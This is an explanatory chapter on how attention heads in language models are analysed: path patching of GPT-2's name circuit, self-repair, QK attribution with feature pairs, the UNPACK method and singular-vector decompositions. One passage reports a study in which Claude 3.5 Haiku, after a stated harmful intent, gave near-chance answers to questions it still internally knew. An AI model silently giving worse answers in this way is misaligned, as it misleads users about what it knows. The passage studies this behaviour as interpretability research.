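Wang and colleagues used path patching on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely. They worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads that are mostly responsible for this preference.

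Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raise the logit of "Mary" most directly. These *name-mover heads* attend from the last word to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy that name. In tests on other names, they put the name they read among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers' OV circuits would copy "John" just as well, so the model's answer depends on their attending to "Mary". Wang and colleagues expected the queries to explain this attention, since "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key could hold little about the task. Path patching into the queries pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Replacing these heads' contributions to the queries with those from sentences with three unrelated names made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and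 colleagues call the four heads *S-inhibition heads*, where S is the subject, "John". These heads attend from the last word to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

The S-inhibition heads write two signals into the queries. One identifies the name to avoid, and the other the position of the first "John", regardless of which name is there. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences where one signal was random or reversed. The table gives the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

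| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position signal matters more than the name signal. The sum of ±2.31 for position and ±0.99 for the name (0 when the name is random) fits the six values with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Reversing both signals makes the name movers attend to "John", and the model then prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

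The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from what other heads wrote at the second one. Path patching into their values identified two pairs of heads. One pair, the *duplicate-token heads*, attends from the second "John" to the first. The other pair consists of induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Their keys at "went" depend on two previous-token heads. Patching both pairs to alter the position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

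One route through this circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the induction heads' output enters the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. The induction heads here signal where "John" appeared before, whereas in the two-layer model they predicted the next word. The name movers' queries contain a pointer to a position, which neither an attention plot nor the token table would reveal.

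If the model avoids whichever name appears twice, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should make it do worse. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" came between the two mentions of "John", the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also say they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, so their explanation doesn't trace the model's attention all the way back to the words in the prompt.

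### Pointers in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a similar use of pointers in much larger models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink without seeing what the other does, then asked what one character believes a container holds.

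Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. It stores the character and object marks at the position of the matching drink, where they act as an address, and copies the marks named in the question to the last token, where they act as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's own mark. A second lookup uses that mark to retrieve the drink itself. They call each lookup a *lookback*. Unlike an induction head, which relies on the current token's own embedding for its query, a lookback matches a pointer and an address that the model has written beforehand, so the score comes from the last of the four terms above.

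The clearest evidence comes from patching the last token. The original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In the other story the correct answer is tea, which comes first. Copying the last token's vector from the other story into the original made the model answer "tea" when the patch was applied after layer 56, as expected if the vector held the answer itself. At layers 34 to 52, the same patch made the model answer "beer", which is the right answer in neither story. The vector at those layers evidently encoded "the first drink", and the model looked that up in the original story.

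They tested the address side by replacing the vectors at the drinks' positions with vectors from a story that told the same two events in the opposite order. In layers 33 to 38, this patch made the model switch to the other drink, as it should if each position now carried the other's address. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. These patches replace the residual stream vector at a position, or a subspace of it, so they locate the layers in which a lookup happens but not the heads that perform it.

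### Removing a head whose work others take over

Many of these conclusions rest on removing or replacing a component and measuring the damage, which can be misleadingly small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now copied "Mary" to the output. They selected eight of these and called them *backup name-mover heads*. They suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

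McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared the layer's *direct effect*, which is what its output adds to the leading answer's logit if everything else stays the same, with the *total effect* of replacing it and letting later layers respond. When they replaced a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit but do so less when the answer has less support.

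In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while the model processed ordinary text from its training data. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves every other contribution slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head directly adds 0.5. If removing that head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger after rescaling, the logit drops by only 0.21, even though no other component has changed its output.

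Some repair may be a side effect of how layers normally interact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven open model families each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even in an intact model. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2, and a layer reversed more when the previous one had written more. Removing a layer in such a model would also remove the reversal, so the damage would understate what the layer had written. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

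When explaining attention, the most useful remedy is to measure the attention itself. If removing an S-inhibition head makes the name movers attend to "John", that is evidence that the head affects where they attend, even if backup heads restore the answer. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect shows how much compensation occurred. McGrath and colleagues point out that this compensation is usually incomplete, so removing components one at a time still gives some signal.

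Researchers can also remove several heads together. Wang and colleagues call a circuit *complete* if it behaves like the whole model after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference when everything else was knocked out. It also passed the completeness test for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues searched step by step for the most damaging set, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit evidently still lacks some heads that matter in combination, and most of the sets found by this search made no sense as a group.

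### Replacements the model would never produce

Removing a head means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement can create effects of its own. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros, but later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. Rushing and Nanda found that, for one head in the last layer of a small model, zeros could increase the correct token's logit on texts where the head had been helping, purely through layer normalisation.

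*Mean ablation* uses the head's average output instead, which keeps whatever is constant across the chosen texts and removes what varies. The choice of texts therefore decides what gets tested. Wang and colleagues' original sentences always repeat a name, and averaging over them would have preserved that clue, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged only over sentences from the same template, to preserve the grammar at each position. *Resample ablation* uses the output from another real text, which is a vector the model can produce, but the results vary with the text, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the results over 15 replacements.

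Even with realistic vectors, a patched run mixes two texts, and the two sides of an attention score may no longer match. Prakash and colleagues met this problem in stories that state whether one character can see the other. To find where the model keeps this information, they patched it from a story in which the character can see into one in which the character can't. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, neither patch changed the answer, because the first updated only the address and the second only the pointer, so the two no longer matched. Patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards.

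## Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Patching can show that an S-inhibition head changed a name mover's query, and splitting the attention score by component gives the size of the change. But a head's contribution isn't labeled, so an analyst still has to work out whether the head wrote a name, a position or something else. *QK attribution* splits the same score into terms, one for each pair of features active at the query and key positions, and both features in a pair have labels that people can read.

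### Multiplying out the score

An SAE trained on the residual stream at the head's input writes the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_f a_{i,f}\, d_f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_{i,f}$ is its activation at that position, $b$ is a constant that the SAE adds everywhere, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the SAE's error. Substituting this for both vectors in $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

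$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_{i,f}\, a_{j,g} \left(d_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_g\right) + (\text{terms with } b) + (\text{terms with } \varepsilon)$$

The number in the first brackets is an entry in the weight table for features, which is the same for every text. A pair contributes only if both of its features are active, so most of the interference in that table does not affect the score on any one prompt. With 100 active features on each side, plus the bias and the error, there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. These terms add up exactly to the score, apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which shrinks them all equally. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by absolute value and list the two labels of each pair side by side.

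A term that pairs the constant on the query side with a feature on the key side raises or lowers the score of every position with that feature, whatever the query token is.

Kamath and colleagues give the formula for heads without rotary embeddings and say that the approach extends to the common variants. With rotary embeddings, the distance between the two positions is known for any single score, so the query-key matrix for that distance can replace $W_{QK}$. The sum is still exact, but each term then depends partly on distance, which the feature labels don't include.

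### Normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies by learned weights. Only the division is nonlinear, because the standard deviation depends on all the features. The usual solution, as in attribution graphs, is to freeze the standard deviation at its recorded value and apply the same steps to each feature's vector. Any learned bias that the normalization adds goes into $b$.

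The terms still add up to the true score, but they no longer predict exactly what happens when someone changes a feature. Suppose that, after the mean is subtracted, a query vector consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4. The whole vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 leaves parts of 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst removes the longer part and keeps the denominator frozen at 5, the other part stays at 0.6. In the real model, the denominator shrinks to 3 and the remaining part grows to 1.0, so its contribution to every score rises by two thirds.

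### Two matches in one score

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that two separate matches raise the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and a "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the query matches the same feature in the key. They saw no strong contributions from the cross terms. The table below shows the pattern with made-up activations (in brackets) and weight entries.

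| Query feature | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (5) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (4) | 4 × 5 × 0.30 = 6.00 | 4 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.08 | 6.08 |
| "name of aunt or uncle" (3) | 3 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 3 × 2 × 0.50 = 3.00 | 3.15 |
| Total | 6.15 | 3.08 | 9.23 |

The near-zero cross terms rule out a simpler account, in which the head matches one blended property of the query with one blended property of the key. The table would then have rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. With 6 and 3 on the diagonal, the product of the two cross terms would have to be 18, for example if each were about 4.24.

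The two accounts make different predictions for other texts. If the prompt ended in "Aunt Jane", the query would have the aunt feature but not the "Mary" feature. "Sue" would then score 3.15 using the table above, but 3 + 4.24 = 7.24 in the blended version, because there any aunt's name would attract the head to the token after "Mary".

Kamath and colleagues call even the version with two matches a dramatic oversimplification. Several other pairs contributed, including one between the constant on the query side and general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is.

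### Earlier versions

The sum over pairs predates its use on Claude. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. One head in the model's second attention layer attends from each move to the opponent's moves. The paper splits this head's score from the token at position 14 to the token at position 13. The largest contributors were the position embedding and features for a move by white at position 13, and the position embedding and a feature for a move by black at position 14. Position helps because the players take turns, so a move's position mostly indicates its colour.

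He and colleagues also stated a limitation that applies to every later version. The method explains each score separately, but it doesn't explain the scores' relative strength, which determines the softmax output.

A few months later, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) applied the formula to GPT-2 small. In the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", an induction head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The top feature pairs joined a "Web" feature in the query to a "the previous token was Web" feature in the key. This is the match between X and prev(X) that Anthropic later described as the general form of an induction head. Another head attends to square brackets regardless of the current token. Ge and colleagues traced this mainly to a bias term, so a list of feature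 pairs without the bias would have missed the main cause.

Analyzing features also separated two mechanisms that a circuit of heads had merged. On Wang and colleagues' task of picking a name, GPT-2 small uses the same heads whichever name comes first, but Ge and colleagues found that the features involved depend on the order. If "Mary" comes after "and", the name movers attend to her name through a feature for something that follows "and". If "Mary" comes first, the model relies on a feature for the likely main topic of the text. Ge and colleagues describe this interpretation as non-rigorous and warn that their analysis is specific to certain inputs.

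The method depends on the SAE's features matching the properties the head uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on the same name task. They built a reference dictionary from known labels (the two names and their order) and compared SAE features with it. The SAEs found interpretable features, but editing those features controlled the model less well than editing the reference ones. They also described two faults. In *feature occlusion*, an SAE learns only the larger of two relevant properties, even when they differ only slightly in size. In *over-splitting*, it breaks a yes-or-no property into many features with no clear meaning.

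### "Aunt Sally" again

Kamath and colleagues went further than earlier studies by choosing heads systematically, based on their loadings on the edges of an attribution graph, and by testing the resulting feature pairs in a commercial model. The "Aunt Sally" prompt needs two explanations, one for each step of induction.

The heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" respond to name features in general, and to features for the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" up and down, but only in the input the selected heads used to compute their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so any head that still attended to "Sally" would still have copied it. As the scale went negative, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

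They had to steer 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, or fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of all the other heads. The test therefore supports the explanation for a large group of heads together, but it doesn't show that every head in the group relies on the pair. It also doesn't show that the general preference for names is useless on its own, because a feature with a negative scale lowers the score for "Sally" instead of only ceasing to raise it.

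The other step of induction happens at "Sally", where the model needs to record that the previous token was "Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges between these two tokens went through the same few heads. In their scores, "first name" features in the query matched "title preceding name" features in the key, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." So on this prompt the heads' attention depended on "Aunt" being a title, whereas a textbook previous-token head attends one position back whatever the token is. In a text with several titles, each name should attend to the nearest one, and these feature pairs don't explain how it would. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

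### The opposite of "petit"

Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). The earlier attribution graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that special heads invert the meaning of their input. The graph couldn't confirm this, and it didn't show why such heads would invert "petit" in this prompt but not elsewhere.

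Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find a limited set of heads carrying these edges. The attention scores of these heads came partly from "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When they weakened the "opposite" features in the query, the model stopped answering "grand" and instead predicted "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

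This result explains when the heads act. The word "contraire" helps determine whether a head attends to "small", but it has no effect on what the OV circuit would do to "small" if the head attended there. A graph with frozen attention patterns can show the change from "small" to "large" but not how the attention depends on "contraire".

### Finding the correct option

In another prompt, the user asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The researchers had earlier guessed that the model marks 1945 as correct and that a query at the end of the prompt looks for this mark.

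QK attribution supported the guess. The heads that move the answer match "correct answer" features in the key both with the constant part of the query and with features indicating that the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. So these heads favor correct answers by default, and favor them more strongly when the model has to choose an option. In the steering tests, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and, in two other versions, also added those features to option A or option C. They report that the tests confirmed the mechanism.

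The analysis doesn't fully explain how the model works out which option is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with "end of World War II" features in the question. Error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the computation couldn't be traced further.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic used the same feature pairs to study how a statement of harmful intent affects Haiku's answers. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but when the researchers put such a statement before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of the questions, so the model still represented the correct answer. But the heads that usually attend to the right option now gave the two options similar scores.

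The researchers identified one feature responsible for this, which is active in texts where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. They expected this "refuse and redirect" feature in the query to interact negatively with "correct answer" features in the key, but that interaction was negligible. The feature instead interacted negatively with a group of "harm detection" features. In one of the answer-selecting heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The list of pairs ruled out a plausible explanation that was consistent with the plotted attention patterns.

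Weakening the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and doing so only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. Intervening on the keys worked less well. Weakening "harm detection" on the right option didn't reliably restore the answers, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that the model spreads its assessment of harm over many layers and features. They also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they can't yet describe.

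### Heads that check a statement

Haiku's "Yes" to a yellow banana and "No" to a red one came from two sets of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call *concordance heads* and *discordance heads*. The two sets' scores depend in opposite ways on the colour in the query and "banana" in the key. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence for this. The heads seem to check directly whether the colour in the question fits with "banana". When a concordance head finds a match, it moves information that activates a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". A discordance head that finds a mismatch activates a feature for discordant statements.

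The researchers could flip the answer by swapping "yellow" for "red" in the queries, or by scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head. Scaling several heads together strengthened the effect. But turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication. The asymmetry fits this idea but doesn't show what the separate checks are.

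The same heads appear in arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". Both prompts have the same first number and stated result, and in both a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 is active at "23". In the concordance heads, this feature interacts positively with "5" in the key and negatively with "6", and in the discordance heads the signs are reversed. The two sums differ in the key and share the query, the reverse of the banana prompts. Again there was no clear sign that the model first computes 23 or 24. The evidence for the sums is attention patterns and the signs of the contributions, which is weaker than the steering evidence for the banana.

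The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which can be computed without using any features, support the interpretation. They skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Elhage and colleagues had used positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head matches like with like, so one would expect negative eigenvalues in a head that responds to a mismatch.

### What a ranked list can miss

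The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. He and colleagues counted about 1,000 active features at each position even in their small Othello model, which makes about a million pairs for one score. Sorting the pairs by size makes the list readable, but the many small pairs can add up to more than the few large ones. If the ten largest of 10,000 pairs add up to 4 and the others average only 0.001 each, the others add up to about 10. An analyst who reads only the top ten should at least check how much of the score they account for.

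Kamath and colleagues call their approach "somewhat brute force". Head loadings limit the number of scores that need explaining, and the paper's interface can also add up each feature's contributions over all its partners, like the totals in the "Mary Sue" table. Totals are quicker to read but don't show which features were paired, so a reader can't tell from the totals in that table whether there were two separate matches or one blended match.

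*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains one dictionary for queries and another for keys, together with a mask that learns to keep only a few pairs of features. The premise is that most pairs only add interference, which barely changes the attention pattern after the softmax. Learning the mask during training lets the method discard many small terms together, whereas someone reading a ranked list of pairs leaves out the small terms only by stopping partway down.

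The error terms cause more trouble in a score than in most places, because the score multiplies two incomplete descriptions. Suppose the features and the constant account for 80% of what matters in the query and 80% of what matters in the key. If the errors point the same way as the rest, the terms without any error make up only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. Listing the error terms next to the others makes this gap visible but doesn't reveal what the errors contain. In both multiple-choice studies, the unexplained part lay where the researchers most wanted to look.

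Labels can also be too coarse. In the version of the "Aunt Sally" text that also mentions "Uncle Bob", a feature labelled "name of aunt or uncle" should be active on both names, so the label alone can't explain a preference for "Sally". Perhaps the feature is more active on one of them, or a finer feature accounts for the preference, as "token after 'Mary'" does in "Aunt Mary Sue". Steering on the original prompt tests what a direction does, so it can't show whether the label describes that direction correctly. The faults that Makelov and colleagues found make the problem worse, because a property that an SAE has occluded never appears in the list, and one that it has over-split appears as many small contributions.

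### One prompt is not a rule

Each list explains one score on one prompt. The weight entry for a pair of features is the same on every prompt, but different text activates different features. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role on the prompt they are studying, and don't generally expect it to be a head's only role across a broader range of text. The concordance heads are the best evidence in their study that a role can carry over, since they check statements about both colours and sums, though these are only two kinds of statement.

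The multiple-choice result shows that an explanation can be correct for one prompt without being a general rule. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which the options came before the question. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the options can't use the question, and no "correct answer" feature can mark the right option there. Some Llama 3 models still did nearly as well as when the question came first, and almost the same heads had the largest direct effect on the answer.

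This doesn't refute the finding about Haiku, where the question came first. The post covers only Llama 3 models and ranks heads only by their direct effects, and its author grants that a circuit using "correct answer" features could involve the same heads or work indirectly. But the post's results make it likely that heads of this kind can select an option in more than one way. Anyone who defined the head by the feature pair from the World War II prompt would predict failure on prompts that some models can answer.

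### Attribution without trained features

Listing pairs of features requires a good SAE or transcoder at every layer. UNPACK, the method in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), doesn't need SAEs or transcoders because it splits the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote. It takes one run of the model and no training, gradients or interventions.

UNPACK never forms pairs. On the key side, it holds the whole query vector fixed and splits the score among the components that wrote to the key position:

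$$s_{ij} = \sum_c x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j^{(c)}$$

Here $x_j^{(c)}$ is what component $c$ wrote at position $j$. On the query side, UNPACK keeps the key whole and splits the query. If the "Mary Sue" table had components in place of features, the key side of UNPACK would give the column totals, 6.15 and 3.08, and the query side would give the row totals, 6.08 and 3.15. Splitting only one side at a time keeps the number of terms linear in the number of components, but it doesn't show which part of the query matched which part of the key.

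The method handles layer normalization as described above, using one recorded denominator for all components, and leaves out the bias terms. It measures a component's influence on a head's pattern by the standard deviation of the component's contributions across the key positions. A component that adds 3 to every score leaves the pattern unchanged and gets 0, while one that adds 3 to only one of three positions gets 1.41.

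To explain an output, UNPACK starts from the logit of the predicted word and passes credit backwards. At an attention head it divides the credit among the positions the head read from, then among the components that wrote there, and repeats this until all the credit has reached the input tokens. One version follows only the keys, while another gives a third of the credit each to the keys, the queries and the values. Chen and colleagues tested both on 100 prompts of the "Mary and John" type with GPT-2 small, where the token that should get the most credit is the name the model predicts. They also compared dividing credit among positions by attention weight alone with dividing it by how far each position's value agrees with what attention wrote.

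| Credit follows | Division among positions | Correct name ranks above first mention of the other name | Correct name ranks first of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | Attention weight | 55% | 2% |
| Keys only | Agreement with output | 78% | 21% |
| Keys, queries and values | Attention weight | 99% | 64% |
| Keys, queries and values | Agreement with output | 99% | 97% |

Much of the gap between 64% and 97% comes from the attention sink at the beginning-of-text marker, which received credit along with attention. In the name mover heads, the marker's value had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the heads' output, compared with 0.93 for the correct name, so the rule based on agreement gives the marker little credit.

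The advantage of following all three inputs makes sense on this task, because the signal that the S-inhibition heads write into the name movers' queries determines the answer, and a method that treats queries as given can't trace that signal.

The correct name could rank high just because the model copies it from the text. Chen and colleagues therefore also traced credit for the wrong answer, the repeated name. Its first mention got 22.2% of the positive credit, but its second mention, where the name becomes a repeat, got 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, a name in the same place as the second mention got 23.9% when it was the target and 8.7% when the target was an unrelated name. So the repetition cancelled nearly all of the credit that copying would have given. The gap between the two mentions also appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters,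 though it was much smaller in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the next smaller and next larger models.

The recursion can also start from a head to find which earlier heads shaped it. Chen and colleagues checked the three links that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. S-inhibition heads appeared in the name movers' queries in every run, with a median rank of 1. Duplicate-token heads appeared in the S-inhibition heads' values in 95% of runs, and induction heads in 96%. Previous-token heads appeared in the induction heads' keys in 98% of runs.

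The researchers had already filtered the lists behind these ranks to the right input (query, key or value). Without such a filter, MLP layers and early heads accumulate credit simply because so many paths run through them, and the researchers say that ranking without a prior hypothesis remains an open problem.

Wang and colleagues couldn't say why the S-inhibition heads in the older circuit attend where they do. In UNPACK's full rankings, the induction heads and duplicate-token heads contribute strongly to the S-inhibition heads' keys, appearing in 93% and 91% of runs respectively. This would mean that the heads that detect the repeated name also help draw the S-inhibition heads' attention to it. Chen and colleagues leave testing this link by intervention to future work.

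A separate test of the strength scores used ordinary text. It removed single components from the input to later attention layers and measured how much worse each Pythia model predicted the text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the loss in prediction quality was between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which components influence later attention, though this test doesn't check the paths that the recursion builds from them.

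All the results on paths come from a single task with a known circuit. Components are also harder to interpret than features. "Previous-token head" is a useful label only because other researchers had already studied that head, and an unfamiliar MLP layer has no such label. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of layers. The model with 6.9 billion parameters took much longer to process than GPT-2 small, and Chen and colleagues expect that models above 10 billion may need shortcuts, such as low-rank approximations of the key side.

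## Low-rank subspaces of queries and keys

Feature pairs and component lists describe the residual stream in units defined independently of the head, but a head reads only a small part of the stream. In GPT-2 small, a 64-entry query is computed from a 768-entry vector, so that vector could change in 704 independent directions without changing the query. An analyst can therefore start from the head's weights and look for the directions it does read.

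### Splitting the query-key matrix

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones, each built from a single pair of directions:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_k$ are directions on the query side, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and the $v_k$ are the same on the key side. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is never negative and sets the strength of the pair. The number of pairs with a nonzero $\sigma_k$ is the matrix's *rank*, which can't exceed the length of a query. Putting this sum into the formula for a score gives

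$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A term contributes a lot only if the query-side vector has a large component along $u_k$ and the key-side vector has a large component along $v_k$. The matrix used earlier for token pairs, with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), has two terms. The first has strength 3 and pairs "Aunt" in the query with "Sally" in the key. The second has strength 1 and pairs "Sally" in the query with "Aunt" in the key. The score of 3 from "Aunt" to "Sally" comes entirely from the first term.

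In GPT-2 small, each score is the exact sum of at most 64 such terms, with no dictionary or error term. Giving every pair of components its own term would produce 20,736 terms per score for a head in the last layer.

Most of the 64 singular values should be close to zero if the head looks for only a few things. Suppose training rewards a head for giving a high score to the pair of one query vector $x$ and one key vector $y$. Franco and Crovella (2024) prove in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that, of all rank-1 matrices of a given size, the one that gives this pair the highest score has the direction of $x$ on the query side and the direction of $y$ on the key side. They suggest that training therefore tends to align singular vectors with the things a head has to match.

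### Tracing GPT-2's name task

Franco and Crovella tested this idea on 256 prompts of the "Mary and John" type. They studied heads that put more than half of their weight on one position, leaving out the first position because it acts as a sink. To separate the important terms from the rest, they set aside the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less. For example, if a score of 8 is the sum of 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, this removes the last four terms, which add up to −1, and leaves the 6 and the 3.

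Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, often only two or three. One S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) gave a position a score of 28.1 and a weight of 0.83, and about six terms accounted for this. The same six recurred across prompts. A previous-token head mostly used a single term. A duplicate-token head used many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens, not just one property of them.

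To trace the circuit backwards, they kept only the part of each earlier head's output that lay along the selected directions. Without this filter, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to the name movers' queries. With it, the S-inhibition head in layer 8 stood out, as did two in layer 7 for one name mover.

They compared the most frequent connections in the full trace with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Of the heads in the trace, 52% belonged to that circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of the circuit's heads. The extra heads are not necessarily mistakes. For example, the trace showed that the features name movers use to recognise "Mary" enter the stream very early, which the patching study had not established. When the researchers removed the selected part of an earlier head's output, the model's preference for "Mary" nearly always fell, and strengthening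 that part raised it. The edits were tiny. When they changed only the later head's input, the edited vector generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original.

The short lists of terms are weaker evidence than they seem, because a rule that cancels positive terms against negative ones returns short lists even for meaningless numbers. For example, 64 random numbers with a typical size of 1 can easily add up to 8, and the four or five largest alone reach that total. Testing whether the singular vectors matter requires comparing them with other directions.

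### When a singular vector is a feature

Singular vectors are not guaranteed to be meaningful. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the simplified induction head's matrix has a 5 for matching "Aunt" with "preceded by Aunt" and a 5 for matching "Sally" with "preceded by Sally". Both singular values are therefore 5, and when singular values are equal, the decomposition isn't unique. One valid decomposition has a term for each word. Another has one term for the sum of the two word directions and one for their difference. In the second decomposition, each term contributes 2.5 to a match's score of 5, and neither term represents a single word.

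Singular vectors are also orthogonal to one another, unlike features in superposition. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the two still coincide. They built a small network that had to compress 20 features into 10 dimensions and recover them. They then added an attention head and trained it to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token.

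Without the head, the features formed ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. When the head was added, its matrix developed a single large singular value, whose query-side and key-side vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Those two features also became orthogonal to all the others, which left the other 18 to share the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger version with 100 features and 20 pairs to match, all the matched features aligned with singular vectors. In a smaller run with four pairs to match, the pairs that mattered most for the attention aligned first during training.

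For the case of one pair, the paper proves what the trained matrix looks like. If the columns of $X$ are the features that can occur in the query token, and $x_1$ is the one that matters, the query-side singular vector points along

$$(X X^{\top})^{-1} x_1$$

The singular vector points along $x_1$ only if the features spread evenly in all directions. For example, if two features in a plane are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the formula gives $(1, -0.75)$, which is at right angles to $x_2$ and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $x_1$. The singular vector therefore detects $x_1$ without responding to $x_2$, and it can tilt away from $x_1$ when the two features overlap.

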